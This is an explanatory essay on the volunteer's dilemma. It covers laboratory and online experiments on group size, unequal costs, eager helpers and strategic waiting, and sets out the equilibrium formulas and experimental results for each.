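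Every group of fifteen or more had at least one volunteer. The two largest sizes had only one group at each cost, so their results alone would be weak evidence. But they match what the volunteering rates imply, and those rates are based on many separate decisions. If 18% of people volunteer, the chance that a group of 92 has no volunteer is negligible.

The groups of fifteen are enough to reject the equilibrium. At the higher cost, the equilibrium gives each group a 21% chance of having a volunteer, so all six groups would have one only about once in 11,000 attempts. All six did have one, but this involved some luck, because about one such group in six should fail at the observed volunteering rate of 11%.

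This extra volunteering raised earnings. High-cost groups of fifteen earned more than four and a half times what they would have earned on average in equilibrium. Groups of three did worst compared with what they could have earned with exactly one volunteer, because so many of them had none.

Concern for the group could explain volunteering above the equilibrium rate. At the lower cost, groups of fifteen came close to the best common rate, the one that would maximise the group's earnings if everyone followed it. But people in groups of about a hundred volunteered roughly four times as often as the best common rate for their group. Someone who wanted only to maximise the group's earnings, and who knew how often the others volunteered, would have held back. People in groups of three volunteered much less often than would have been best for them. Subjects seem to have adjusted to group size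 far less than either a selfish or a public-spirited calculation would require.

In a questionnaire afterwards, most participants who had not volunteered strongly agreed that they had expected others to do it. Most denied wanting to avoid earning less than the rest of the group. This sounds like strategic waiting, although people who have just declined to help have some reason to prefer that explanation. The most common reason volunteers gave was that they wanted to make sure they earned something.

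Training may matter too. Economics students volunteered significantly less than others, and they made up about 67% of the subjects in Amsterdam but 18% in Valencia, where volunteering was more common. Once Kopányi-Peuker controlled for field of study, the difference between the cities disappeared. The volunteering rate in one pool of students therefore doesn't reliably predict the rate in other groups.

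### Online workers in teams of up to 300

In all these experiments, volunteering cost money. Hillenbrand and colleagues had volunteers do extra work instead. They advertised an ordinary job on clickworker.de, a German website where people do short tasks for small payments, without mentioning an experiment. Workers received €0.90 for rating 30 online comments, including whether they contained hate speech. They then learned that their team needed one volunteer to rate another 30. If at least one person volunteered, everyone in the team would get a further €0.90. Workers weren't told whether a teammate had already volunteered.

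More than 2,000 workers took part. In teams of three, 51% volunteered, compared with at most 55% in teams of 30 and 300, and the differences were not statistically significant. In a replication with 2,733 people, the rates were between 52% and 55%. At the end, 93% of workers correctly recalled their team's size, so they had not simply overlooked it. At a 51% volunteering rate, a team of three would have had about a 12% chance of getting no volunteer, while the chance in the larger teams would have been close to zero.

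To test whether workers minded doing the second batch of comments, Hillenbrand and colleagues offered it to two further sets of workers whose pay depended only on their own choice. Of those offered €0.90 for the work, 68% agreed to do it, compared with 27% of those offered nothing. So most people regarded the work as a burden. The 53% average in the team conditions lies between these figures, which suggests that some workers held back because a teammate might do the job.

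The same comparison shows that the task differed considerably from the theoretical game, in which every player has a positive cost of volunteering that is smaller than the benefit. If those two sets of workers were typical, about 27% of people would have done the extra work for nothing and about 32% would have refused even with €0.90 at stake for themselves, so only about 41% fit the game's assumption. In a team of 30, the chance that none of a worker's 29 teammates would have done the work for nothing was about one in 10,000. The 41% therefore had practically no financial reason to volunteer, yet more than half of them must have done so to bring the overall rate up to 53%.

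Mistaken beliefs partly explain this. Hillenbrand and colleagues asked workers how likely it was that at least one teammate would volunteer, and paid them more for accurate answers. In teams of three, the average answer was 61%, and the true figure was 76%. The average answer in teams of 300 was 71%, although the true figure was almost 100%. A worker in a team of 300 who gave the average answer believed there was a 29% chance that everyone's bonus depended on them. With that belief, volunteering seemed worth about 26 cents to the worker, rather than nothing.

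The workers who were most confident that somebody else would volunteer were the most likely to volunteer themselves, which is the opposite of what strategic waiting predicts. Their estimated chance of volunteering rose by about half a percentage point with each extra point of confidence, from about 20% among workers certain that nobody else would volunteer to about 70% among those certain that somebody would.

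Hillenbrand and colleagues call this conditional volunteering. They suggest that workers who thought most people would help did not want to seem lazy or selfish, either to the employer or to themselves. The influence could also run the other way, if workers who had already decided to volunteer assumed that others would too. Asking about beliefs before rather than after the decision made little difference, but workers could have made up their minds before they answered either question. Hillenbrand and colleagues acknowledge that they did not manipulate beliefs and so cannot determine what caused what.

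They also suspected that the purpose of the work mattered, because the ratings were for real research on hate speech. In another experiment with 338 people, they told one group that the additional ratings would be used in a scientific study and a second group that the ratings would only decide the bonus. In the first group, 73% volunteered in teams of three and 64% in teams of 30, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the second group, the rate fell significantly, from 72% to 55%.

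This fits the idea that people think less strategically about work that matters, but the evidence is weak. Volunteering fell by 17 points in one condition and 9 in the other. With roughly 85 workers for each combination of team size and purpose, that 8-point difference could easily be chance. Even without a purpose, a team of 30 is almost certain to have at least one volunteer if each member has a 55% chance of volunteering.

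### How much random error can explain

The first prediction, that individuals volunteer less in larger groups, has mixed support. Franzen found such a decline, as did Goeree, Holt and Smith, but Kopányi-Peuker found no steady decline, and Hillenbrand and colleagues found one only when they removed the purpose of the task. The second prediction, that larger groups are more likely to have no volunteer, failed in every study with a wide enough range of group sizes to test it, because small groups were the most likely to have none.

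Random error can reverse the second prediction, and it accounts well for the averages in the 20-round experiment but less well for other results. In Kopányi-Peuker's experiment, a precision of about 0.27 per euro reproduces the 21% volunteering rate in the low-cost group of 103. The same precision predicts 40% in low-cost groups of three, compared with an observed 31%, and 11% in the high-cost group of 92, compared with an observed 18%. A higher precision would fit the small groups better but the large high-cost group worse. With a single precision, the model predicts a stronger response to group size and cost than people showed.

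Some volunteering rates are also too high to be explained by error of this kind, which can pull a low equilibrium rate up towards 50% but not past it. In Franzen's groups of three, 58% volunteered when the equilibrium rate was 29%, although the sample was small. The online workers' rates were above 50% even in teams of 300. Their costs varied, so the simple model does not strictly apply to them, but it is more natural to suppose that a large share were glad to do the job than that a large share kept making the same mistake. Bergstrom and colleagues favour a similar explanation, in which a minority would rather be the one who helps.

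Whether the additional volunteers are mistaken or willing matters most when the stakes are high, because in quantal response equilibrium people make fewer mistakes when those mistakes lose them more money. If every payoff in the 20-round experiment were five times as large and the precision stayed at 11, the predicted failure probability would rise from 7% in a pair to 18% in a group of twelve, and would still be about 16% in a group of a hundred. Goeree and Holt proved that it would eventually fall to zero, but this would take much larger groups.

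The precision may not stay the same. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey warn against applying an estimate from one experiment to another with different subjects and payments. But if large groups succeed only because volunteering by mistake costs little, these experiments give little reason to expect success where a volunteer could lose their job. If large groups succeed because some people would volunteer anyway, success elsewhere would depend on how many such people there are and how much they are willing to give up.

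## Unequal costs and unequal willingness to act

So far every player has had the same benefit and cost, but real people differ in both. One household has the electricity company's number to hand while another would have to look for it, and some people like being the one who helps. In the equilibrium behind the group-size predictions, a household with a lower cost is less likely to call than one with a higher cost and the same benefit, even though it seems the obvious one to do so.

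### The paradox of the low-cost player

Take two households that both gain U when the power returns, but that face different costs, K₁ and K₂. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that they hold back. As in the game with equal costs, household 1 will randomise only if calling and holding back are worth the same to it on average:

U − K₁ = U × (1 − q₂), so q₂ = K₁/U

The same reasoning for household 2 gives q₁ = K₂/U. Each household's chance of holding back equals the other household's cost ratio.

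Suppose the benefit is 100 and calling costs 20 for household 1 and 80 for household 2. Household 1 then calls 20% of the time and household 2 calls 80% of the time, so the household with the higher cost is four times as likely to call.

This happens because a household's own cost does not affect its own probability of calling. If household 1's cost falls, it will always call unless its neighbour becomes more likely to call. In equilibrium, the neighbour therefore calls more often, and household 1 calls as often as before.

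With n players, the probability that player i holds back is

qᵢ = (U/Kᵢ) × P^(1/(n − 1))

where P is all n cost ratios multiplied together. The lower a player's cost, the more often that player holds back. Diekmann illustrates this with three bystanders who see someone drowning in a lake. If only one of them can swim, the equilibrium makes the other two more likely to jump in. With a benefit of 100, a cost of 40 for the swimmer and a cost of 50 for each of the others, the swimmer jumps in with probability 21% and each non-swimmer with probability 37%.

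The lake example exaggerates the problem a little. A non-swimmer who would probably drown faces a cost greater than the benefit and would stay on the bank even if alone, so the game doesn't describe that person. *Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (Kawagoe, Matsubae and colleagues, 2019) also proves that in groups of three or more, the equilibrium in which everybody randomises disappears when costs differ too much. In the lake example, that happens once the swimmer's cost falls to 25. The paradox is therefore strongest in pairs, where this equilibrium always exists.

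### What students did when costs differed

Diekmann tested the paradox on 328 students, whom Axel Franzen recruited in a university cafeteria in Mannheim. Each read one version of the game and made one choice. The benefit was always 100 points, worth 10 German marks or about $6. The analysis covers the 301 students who correctly worked out what they would earn. The table shows how often students in the two-player versions did not volunteer.

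| Own cost | Other player's cost | Held back, predicted | Held back, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50% | 39% |
| 40 | 50 | 50% | 33% |
| 10 | 50 | 50% | 5% |
| 20 | 80 | 80% | 16% |
| 50 | 40 | 40% | 55% |
| 50 | 10 | 10% | 81% |
| 80 | 20 | 20% | 93% |

The students did the opposite of what the equilibrium predicts. Those with a cost of 50 should have volunteered more when the other player's cost was lower, but they volunteered much less. When the costs were 20 and 80, the low-cost player should have left it to the other player to volunteer, but volunteered 84% of the time.

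The equilibrium does much better at predicting how often nobody acts. In the three unequal pairs, the observed rates imply failure probabilities of about 18%, 4% and 15%, compared with predictions of 20%, 5% and 16%. This match may be a coincidence, since the equilibrium has the higher-cost player volunteering more often, and in practice the lower-cost player did. That reversal makes volunteering much less costly. With costs of 20 and 80, a pair would spend an average of 68 on volunteering in equilibrium, but only about 22 at the observed rates.

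The results for groups of five were much less clear. When all five players had a cost of 50, 72% held back. When one player had a cost of 40 and the others 50, the player with the lower cost held back 70% of the time, almost the same rate. More surprisingly, the players with a cost of 50 held back only 44% of the time in these groups, so having somebody better placed to act seemed to make them more willing to act themselves. Diekmann suspected that the result from this group of 27 students was a fluke, because three earlier experiments with equal costs had never produced so little holding back. A difference between 40 and 50 may also be harder to notice, or to rely on, among five people than between two.

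The students expected to be paid according to the points they scored, but the experimenters did not match them with partners and instead paid them an amount that depended on the version they had received. So the experiment shows what people choose when they first encounter the game, before they have any experience of what others do.

### Why people look to the lowest-cost player

The game still has n equilibria in which exactly one player acts. If everyone can see who has the lowest cost, the equilibrium in which that player acts is Schelling's prominent solution, also called a focal point. In a group with one low-cost player and four identical others, it is also the only single-volunteer equilibrium that treats identical players identically, since any other would arbitrarily pick one of the four.

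Harsanyi and Selten reached the same answer using a criterion called risk dominance, which favours the equilibrium that players would lose more by abandoning. In a two-player game, this is the equilibrium with the larger product of the two players' losses from departing alone.

With costs of 20 and 80 again, if the low-cost player is the one who acts, that player would lose 80 by holding back, and the other would lose 80 by also volunteering. The product of these losses is 6,400. If the high-cost player is the one who acts, each would lose only 20 by switching, and the product is 400. The low-cost player should act if there is more than a 20% chance that the other won't, while the high-cost player should act only if that chance is above 80%. If neither knows what to expect from the other, both would find it safer for the low-cost player to act.

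Diekmann reports that Selten sketched a proof for groups with one low-cost player. Kawagoe and colleagues use a related criterion to prove a version for groups with several low-cost players. This solution does not get worse as the group grows, unlike the equilibrium in which everybody randomises.

With costs of 20 and 80, however, the low-cost player who volunteers ends up with 80, while the high-cost player gets 100. Diekmann describes the capable player as exploited by the weaker ones. The arrangement gives people a reason to understate how easily they could help, which would undermine the signal the group relies on.

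Expectations can affect who volunteers even when volunteering costs everyone the same amount of money. Bergstrom and colleagues describe an experiment by Vesterlund and others in which groups of three had two minutes to find a volunteer, who would pay 75 cents to raise everyone's earnings from $1 to $2. Women volunteered in 34% of the rounds they played, and men in 21%. According to Guha, men volunteered more in all-male groups because, in mixed groups, they expected women to be more likely to volunteer.

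Groups can also come to rely on members with higher costs. *Evolutionary Stability in the Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma* (He, Wang and Li, 2014) models populations in which more successful strategies spread, with one low-cost player and several identical high-cost players in each group. The equilibrium in which everyone randomises is not stable under this process. Depending on how the population starts out, either the low-cost player always acts and the others never do, or the low-cost player never acts and the others randomise.

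In the second outcome of the lake example, the swimmer stands by and each non-swimmer has a 50% chance of jumping in. That leaves a 25% chance that nobody jumps in, but the swimmer still prefers to wait because this is below the swimmer's cost ratio of 40%. He and colleagues use the two outcomes to explain why queens police eggs in some social insect species and workers do so in others.

### Later tests with unequal costs

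In *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018) had 252 students in Zurich play a game for real money over many rounds. In each round, one player could steal 50 units from each of the others. Any victim could then pay to recover the money for all the victims. In some groups, any victim could do this for 25 units. In others, it would cost one victim 25 units and the rest 35. The computer reshuffled groups and roles after every round. The main analysis covers the first 15 rounds.

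When costs were equal, individual victims acted 47% of the time in pairs and 24% of the time in groups of five. When costs were unequal, the low-cost victim acted 88% of the time in pairs and 73% in groups of five, and the others almost never acted. At both sizes, groups with unequal costs recovered the money more often, even though the experimenters had only raised the cost of acting for everyone but one member. The unequal costs helped by making it clear whose job it was to act.

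The gap between 88% and 73% suggests that some diffusion remained. But the gap shrank with practice, and in the last five of those rounds low-cost victims acted 90% of the time in pairs and 84% in groups of five. Przepiorka and Diekmann think people in larger groups took longer to notice that one member had a lower cost, even though the instructions said so. This would also explain why the results from Diekmann's five-player groups, who had only one try, were so hard to interpret. Przepiorka and Diekmann looked for the effect of practice only after seeing the main results, and say further experiments need to confirm it.

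The lowest-cost player may act because acting is profitable or because that player stands out. An earlier experiment by the same two researchers hints that standing out matters. *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* (Diekmann and Przepiorka, 2015) reports a version of the experiment in which recovering the stolen 50 units cost more than they were worth. A selfish player would never act in that version, so there is no equilibrium with a volunteer that risk dominance could select.

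Many of the 216 subjects acted anyway, and groups still relied mainly on the member with the lowest cost to act. At least one victim acted 60% of the time when one had a cost of 55 and the others had a cost of 65, compared with 44% when all had a cost of 55. In the ordinary volunteer's dilemma, the corresponding figures were 81% and 73%. But people who enjoy punishing a thief will enjoy it more when it costs them less, so incentives could still explain part of the difference.

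Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory game. Przepiorka and Diekmann describe a field experiment by Cramer and others in which people heard somebody fall off a ladder. Students were less likely to help when another person was present, but trained nurses with another person present were as likely to help as people who were alone. Helping is easier for nurses, and they may also feel that they are the ones who should do it.

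Kawagoe and colleagues report that Healy and Pate also found that low-cost players volunteered more often in the laboratory. Their own experiment, at Chuo University in Tokyo, shows when this pattern does not hold. Volunteering cost low-cost players 200 yen and high-cost players 400 yen, but the benefit varied separately for each type.

| Group | Benefit, low-cost player | Benefit, high-cost player | Low-cost volunteering rate | High-cost volunteering rate |
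|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | 600 | 600 | 87% | 13% |
| Pair | 600 | 1,000 | 80% | 40% |
| Pair | 350 | 600 | 33% | 47% |
| Three, one with low cost | 1,000 | 1,000 | 75% | 38% |
| Three, one with low cost | 1,000 | 1,800 | 33% | 54% |
| Three, one with low cost | 600 | 1,000 | 33% | 46% |

The low-cost player has the lower cost ratio in every row, so risk dominance always predicts that this player will volunteer. Yet the high-cost players volunteered more often in three of the six cases. Kawagoe and colleagues conclude that risk dominance explains little and quantal response equilibrium fits better.

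A more charitable reading is that players may have had trouble telling who should act. When both types had the same benefit, the low-cost player was the obvious choice and usually acted. When the high-cost player had more to gain, the low-cost player was still better placed by cost ratio, but the high-cost player was better placed by benefit minus cost. A focal point has to be easy to see, and players had to do division to find this one. The samples are also small, with only 12 or 15 low-cost players in each row.

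Unequal costs can also leave a group with more than one obvious volunteer. In another version with equal benefits of 1,000, two of the three players had the low cost. Each of those two volunteered only 54% of the time, and in two of the thirteen groups nobody volunteered. The difference in cost ruled out the third player, but the other two still faced the original dilemma.

### People who want to be the one who helps

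People with identical costs can still differ in how they feel about helping. Bergstrom and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish people who want the job done from people who want to do it themselves. They put people in groups of two to eight and gave $10 to all but one member. Any of the others could volunteer to give up $1 in some sessions or $4 in others, and the member with nothing would then receive $10 minus that amount. Only the first volunteer paid.

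The volunteers' timing showed their motives. Members had 30 seconds to volunteer, and could also choose in advance to do so at the first possible instant or the last, without learning whether anyone else had volunteered. Someone who only wants the unlucky person to get the money should wait until the last instant, because the help will arrive either way and another person may pay for it. Only someone who would rather pay themselves has a reason to go first.

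Bergstrom and colleagues call people who went first "let-me-do-it" types. "Last-resort" types would prefer that somebody else helped, but will help if nobody else does. "No-not-me" types won't help even when they are the only person who can. The experimenters estimated how many people were of this last type from the decisions of those who were the sole potential helper. When helping cost $1 and was anonymous, 22% were let-me-do-it types, 38% were last-resort types and 21% were no-not-me types. The remaining 19% volunteered at some point in between, so they don't clearly fit any of the three types.

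The eager share rose to 36% when the experimenters promised to name the helper to everyone in the room. When helping cost $4, it fell to 15% if the helper was anonymous and was 19% if the helper would be named. About 40% refused outright at the higher cost. Group size made no detectable difference to the share who went first, as one would expect if these people don't care whether others might help.

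These estimates may be somewhat high. After each round, the experimenters asked volunteers whether they would prefer to pay or to let another volunteer pay. In three of the four versions, more than three-quarters of those who had gone first said they would rather be the one to pay. In the fourth, where helping cost $4 and the helper would be named, only about half did. Bergstrom and colleagues suggest that the others who went first may have felt that volunteering immediately was right, even though they hoped somebody else would pay.

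A minority of people who always act is enough to reverse the prediction that larger groups fail more often. If they make up a share e of the population and groups form at random, the probability that a group of n contains none of them is (1 − e)^n. The probability of failure cannot exceed this, even if everyone else never acts.

| Group size | 2% always act | 15% always act | 36% always act |
|---|---|---|---|
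| 2 | 96% | 72% | 41% |
| 5 | 90% | 44% | 11% |
| 10 | 82% | 20% | 1% |
| 50 | 36% | 0.03% | under 0.01% |
| 200 | 2% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

If 15% of people are eager to help, a group of 29 has more than a 99% chance of including at least one of them. Even 2% is enough if the group is large. Bergstrom and colleagues point to bone marrow registries, which about 2% of eligible Americans have joined. Most marrow donors give even though the registry contains other equally suitable donors, so they can't be acting only as a last resort. In the experiment, subjects on such a registry were also about 14 percentage points more likely to volunteer at the first instant, but there were only 23 of them.

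The calculation assumes that group members are independent draws from the population and that the eager share, e, stays the same. Either assumption can easily fail. A group whose members chose to join it, or whose leaders selected them, may contain far fewer eager helpers than its size suggests. In the experiment, e fell as the cost rose, from 36% to 19% for a $3 increase when the experimenters named helpers. Nobody can safely extrapolate from a few dollars to a life-changing sacrifice, but a greater sacrifice clearly leaves fewer people eager to help. Donating a kidney is a far greater sacrifice than donating marrow, and Bergstrom and colleagues note that the supply of unpaid kidney donors falls far short of the need.

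### Volunteering as insurance

A person can also volunteer every time without any wish to help. In Guha's model, people who follow the maximin strategy plan for the worst case. They assume that nobody else will act, however many others there are, so they volunteer whenever the cost is below the benefit.

In a large group, worst-case reasoners have the same effect as eager helpers, but they react differently to a change in cost. An eager helper volunteers only while the pleasure of helping outweighs the cost, whereas a worst-case reasoner keeps volunteering until the cost reaches U. Guha argues that worst-case reasoning fits Kopányi-Peuker's experiment better, because the higher cost significantly reduced volunteering only in the smallest groups. It also fits the most common reason those volunteers gave, which was that they wanted to be sure of earning something.

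Worst-case reasoning does not explain why some people went first in the experiment by Bergstrom and colleagues. Volunteering at the last instant would have made the help just as certain, so a worst-case reasoner had no reason to hurry. Some people probably volunteer out of generosity and others out of caution, and how many volunteers a group has may depend on which motive the situation brings out.

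The evidence on how many people reason this way is weak. Guha cites estimates ranging from about 5% of a large German sample to 53% of subjects in another study. But several of these studies examined how people divide money, where a "maximin" preference means caring most about whoever gets least. Concern for the worst-off person is a different trait from pessimism about one's own prospects.

Guha also assumes that each group contains the same proportion of worst-case reasoners as the population. If that proportion is 20%, every group of five has one, and the failure probability drops to zero at that size. But if groups form at random, about a third of groups of five have none, and failure becomes rare only in much larger groups.

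The other members' beliefs also matter. Those who expect a reliable volunteer will hold back, and Guha shows that a group can end up worse off when its members overestimate how many reliable volunteers there are. Suppose that 10% of people are worst-case reasoners, but the strategic members of a group of twelve believe the share is 20%. Each calculates a 9% chance that none of the other eleven is a worst-case reasoner. With a cost ratio of 0.1, this is just low enough for them all to hold back. The group then fails 28% of the time, compared with 8% if they had known the true share.

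## Waiting for someone else to act first

In the one-shot game, each household decides once, without seeing what the neighbours do. In a real power cut, a household can wait an hour to see whether the lights come back, and call if they don't. Waiting may spare it the call, but it risks losing an hour of electricity. Game theorists call this version the dynamic volunteer's dilemma. Players choose when to act as well as whether to act, and everyone keeps losing something until somebody does.

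### The price of holding out

Suppose that every household loses £1 for each hour without power and that a call costs £2.50. Waiting one more minute costs a household about 1.7p but saves it £2.50 if a neighbour calls during that minute. The expected saving equals the cost of waiting when the chance of a neighbour calling is 1 in 150. The household should wait if the chance is higher and call if it is lower. Economists call this kind of contest a war of attrition, and lecture notes by the economist Jeremy Bulow use the same condition to find the equilibrium in which both sides randomise.

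Let d be each household's loss per hour. In the symmetric equilibrium, a household's neighbours must together call at a rate of d/K per hour, however many of them there are. Adding the household's own rate gives an average wait for the whole street of

(n − 1)/n × K/d

This is 75 minutes for a pair and about 138 minutes for a street of twelve, approaching 150 minutes as the street grows. So if everyone has the same cost of calling and knows it, larger groups take longer to act, just as they fail more often in the one-shot game. A household also does no better on average than if it had called at once, because the time it spends in the dark cancels the saving from having neighbours who might call, which could have been most of the cost of calling.

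As in the one-shot game, there are also equilibria with a single known caller, who calls immediately because the others never will.

### When only you know your own cost

Waiting can determine who acts if people's costs differ. In *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing*, Bliss and Nalebuff (1984) assumed that everyone values the good equally but knows only their own cost of providing it. In their equilibrium, people with higher costs wait longer, so the person with the lowest cost acts first and nobody else has to. Barbieri, Konrad and Malueg describe delay as the "coordination device" in such games. Bliss and Nalebuff's equilibrium is a more sensible prediction than the one for the three bystanders at the lake, where the swimmer was the least likely to jump in.

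The effect of group size depends on how much costs vary. Suppose each household's cost is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £5. A household with a cost of £1 will then wait about 7 minutes in a pair but 76 minutes in a street of twelve, because it has more reason to hope that one of its eleven neighbours will call. But the street waits only until the household with the lowest cost calls, and the lowest of twelve costs is usually much lower than the lowest of two. The average wait for the first call is (n − 1)/n times the average lowest cost, divided by d. The table gives this wait in minutes for three streets with the same average household cost.

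| Households | All costs £2.50, known to all | Private costs, £1.50 to £3.50 | Private costs, £0 to £5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75 | 65 | 50 |
| 3 | 100 | 80 | 50 |
| 6 | 125 | 89 | 36 |
| 12 | 138 | 91 | 21 |
| 100 | 149 | 90 | 3 |

In the last column, every household waits longer as the street grows, but the power comes back sooner. In the middle column, costs vary too little for the power to come back sooner, and the wait settles at about 90 minutes. A very large street almost certainly has a household whose cost is close to £1.50, but even that household can gain by waiting.

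Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, compared four versions of the game. Players either could or could not see whether anyone had acted, and either did or did not know one another's costs and benefits. The year before, Weesie had applied the game to household chores, such as getting up for a crying child. A parent who can hear whether the other has got up has a reason to wait a while. But players who cannot observe one another lose time and learn nothing by waiting, so they volunteer either immediately or never.

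Weesie found that with enough uncertainty about costs, a larger group may be more likely to produce the good, which never happens in the versions where players know everyone's costs. In an example with simultaneous choices, if everyone's cost is known to be half the benefit, the probability that nobody volunteers rises from 25% in a pair to 47% in a group of twelve. If each player's cost is instead private and equally likely to be anything between zero and U, that probability is still 25% in a pair but falls to 13% in a group of twelve. Each member of the larger group is also more likely to volunteer than when costs are known (16% rather than 6%), because some of them have very low costs.

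So the prediction that larger groups do worse depends on people being nearly alike and having no way to choose a volunteer. It still holds if there are small private differences in what people would lose by helping, but large differences overturn it, even when nobody makes a mistake or enjoys being the one who helps.

However, neighbours usually know something about one another. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Multiplayer War of Attrition with Asymmetric Private Information*, extend Bliss and Nalebuff's model to players who differ in ways that others can see, but whose exact valuations of the good are still private. At the start, one player may act immediately. If that player doesn't, only two players might act for a period, then a third joins them, and so on. Everyone else waits for a fixed time, however much they privately want the good. For instance, if the whole street knows that one household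 has a generator, that household may not call in the first hour even if it badly needs mains power for a reason its neighbours don't know about.

People act sooner in this model if they have lower costs, less patience or a stronger reputation for valuing the good. Someone can therefore end up with the job because others think they care, even when they care no more than anyone else. Li and Zhang find that in a very large society, everyone's welfare depends on the highest value that any player could place on the good. Players who value it less have almost no effect on the delay. They also assume that each player may value the good at less than it costs. Such a player never acts, so a group can wait forever.

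### Experiments with a clock

Otsubo and Rapoport (2008), in *Dynamic Volunteer's Dilemmas over a Finite Horizon*, tested a version with a deadline. Everyone's payoff fell as time passed, and the volunteer always earned less than the others. Subjects mostly did not reach any of the equilibria in which one known person volunteers immediately. On average, they volunteered earlier than the theory predicted, and they volunteered more readily when it cost less. They also differed widely in how much they tried to free ride. People in the one-shot experiments with large groups also volunteered more often than the equilibrium predicts, so the discrepancy with theory remains when people can wait.

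*Other-regarding Preferences in Experimental Dynamic Volunteer's Dilemmas* (Lin, 2013) found some evidence against the idea that people volunteer early because they care about the other players. 112 students in Taipei played in pairs, with payoffs based on Otsubo and Rapoport's. They played 30 rounds against one another, 30 against a computer and then 30 more against one another. The computer copied choices that subjects had made in the first part, so it was as likely to volunteer as a person had been.

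When the cost of volunteering was very high, subjects volunteered at the first moment in 19% of choices against the computer and about 5% of those against people. They refused to volunteer at all in 38% of choices against the computer and about half of those against people. The gap was smaller, but in the same direction, when volunteering cost less. Lin attributes the gap to envy. A subject who volunteered immediately in the high-cost version got 3 points while the other player got about 21, and this may hurt less when the other player is a machine. If so, some people hold out not only to save the cost but also partly because they dislike coming off worse. In Kopányi-Peuker's questionnaire, most people who had not volunteered denied having the second motive, but people don't readily admit to it.

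Waiting did not reduce players' payoffs in the two-minute experiment in which women volunteered more often than men. Babcock, Recalde and colleagues point out in *Gender Differences in Accepting and Receiving Requests for Tasks with Low Promotability* that players should therefore wait until the last second, which makes the game one-shot again. About two-thirds of the volunteers did wait until the last two seconds. Groups of three found a volunteer 84% of the time, compared with 54% in the symmetric equilibrium, although the rate fell from 88% in the first five rounds to 80% in the last five.

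To find out why women volunteered more, Babcock and colleagues repeated the experiment with only men or only women in the room, and the difference disappeared. Over ten rounds, men volunteered an average of 2.3 times in mixed sessions and 2.7 times among other men, while women volunteered 3.4 times in mixed sessions and 2.7 times among other women. If women had simply been more generous, they should have volunteered more than men in the single-sex sessions too. Both sexes seem to have expected women to step forward and adjusted their behaviour accordingly. This is some of the best evidence that people in a volunteer's dilemma respond to what they expect of others, because the experimenters changed those expectations by changing who was in the room.

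In a further experiment, an outsider looked at photographs of a group's three members and asked one of them to volunteer. A third of the volunteers then acted within ten seconds, and 93.5% of groups succeeded. The person asked volunteered 65.5% of the time, and each of the others 14%. The request gave one member a reason to stop waiting and the other two a reason to leave it to that member. The outsiders asked women more often than men.

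### Using delay to separate the explanations

Diffusion of responsibility and strategic waiting both predict that people in groups will be less likely to help. In a one-shot experiment, somebody who no longer feels responsible looks the same as somebody who is willing to help but hopes another person will. Campos-Mercade used timing to tell them apart. People who feel too little responsibility should not help at all. Those who are willing to help should still do so in a group, but later than they would alone, because somebody else might act first.

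The experiment took place at the University of Copenhagen with 80 subjects, of whom 56 were bystanders and 24 were victims throughout. The instructions called them active and passive participants. In each round, a victim began with 20 points and lost one every second until a bystander helped or 20 seconds had passed. Each bystander had 24 points, and the first to help lost a fixed 4 points. Unlike in most earlier experiments, bystanders gained no points when the victim was helped, so U could only be the value that they themselves placed on the victim being helped.

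Each victim had one, two or four potential helpers, and the bystanders knew how many. For the first seven rounds, bystanders chose in advance how many seconds to wait before helping if nobody else had. This showed how long each bystander intended to wait, even when someone else helped first. In seven more rounds, they watched a real clock and could stop it at any moment.

A lone bystander who cares enough about the victim should help immediately, since waiting costs the victim points and saves the bystander nothing. In a group, each second is like a small volunteer's dilemma. If d is now the value a bystander places on sparing the victim one more second of loss, the symmetric equilibrium probability of helping in a given second is

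1 − (K/(K + d))^(1/(n − 1))

A bystander who values the victim's points as much as their own has a K of 4 and a d of 1. With two such bystanders, each has a 20% chance of helping in any given second if nobody has helped yet. With four, each has a 7% chance. These bystanders give up after about 16 seconds, when the victim has no more than 4 points left to save. If all bystanders are like this, the victim should also wait longer in a larger group and be slightly less likely to get help at all.

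The table gives the results of the first seven rounds. The averages use a time of 20 seconds for a bystander who never helped or a victim who never got help.

| Potential helpers | Chose to help immediately | Chose never to help | Bystander's average wait | Victim's average wait | Victims who got help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.7% | 25.0% | 5.6 seconds | 5.6 seconds | 75.0% |
| 2 | 17.9% | 28.6% | 9.5 seconds | 4.2 seconds | 92.9% |
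| 4 | 11.1% | 35.3% | 11.0 seconds | 3.2 seconds | 98.2% |

Adding a second bystander cut the share who helped immediately by 43 percentage points but raised the share who never helped by less than 4, which was not statistically significant. Most of those who no longer helped immediately were still willing to help later. Strategic waiting predicts this pattern, which is hard to explain as a loss of responsibility. Helpers lost 4 points no matter when they helped, so a bystander who meant to help eventually had no selfish reason to delay except the hope that somebody else would do it first.

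One could object that a person who feels less responsible may also feel less urgency, since Darley and Latané themselves found slower reporting. Campos-Mercade defines diffusion of responsibility more narrowly, as something that makes it psychologically easier not to help. A looser definition could account for some delay, but we would still need to explain why people who were willing to pay let the victim lose points needlessly.

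Diffusion of responsibility might still explain the significant increase in the share who never helped, from 25% to 35.3%. But strategic waiting would also raise that share, because a willing bystander with three others to rely on will sometimes leave the job to them entirely. The timing results therefore show that strategic waiting occurred, but they don't rule out other causes.

### The selfish minority

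The victims' results contradict the model with identical bystanders. Nobody helped in 14 of the 56 cases with a single bystander, 4 of the 56 with two and 1 of the 56 with four. Victims in groups also waited less on average, although those differences were not significant. The pattern was similar in the rounds with a real clock, where 78.6%, 87.5% and 92.2% of victims received help.

Campos-Mercade attributes this to a selfish minority of about 30%. Each subject faced all three group sizes, so he could check whether the same people kept refusing, and they mostly did. Subjects who didn't help when they were alone refused in 87% of their group decisions, compared with 16% for those who did help alone.

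If 30% of people never help, a lone bystander will be one of them 30% of the time, both members of a pair will be 9% of the time, and all four members of a group will be less than 1% of the time. The observed failure rates were 25%, 7% and 2%, respectively. On this account, victims went without help when they met nobody willing to give it, which was less likely with a larger group.

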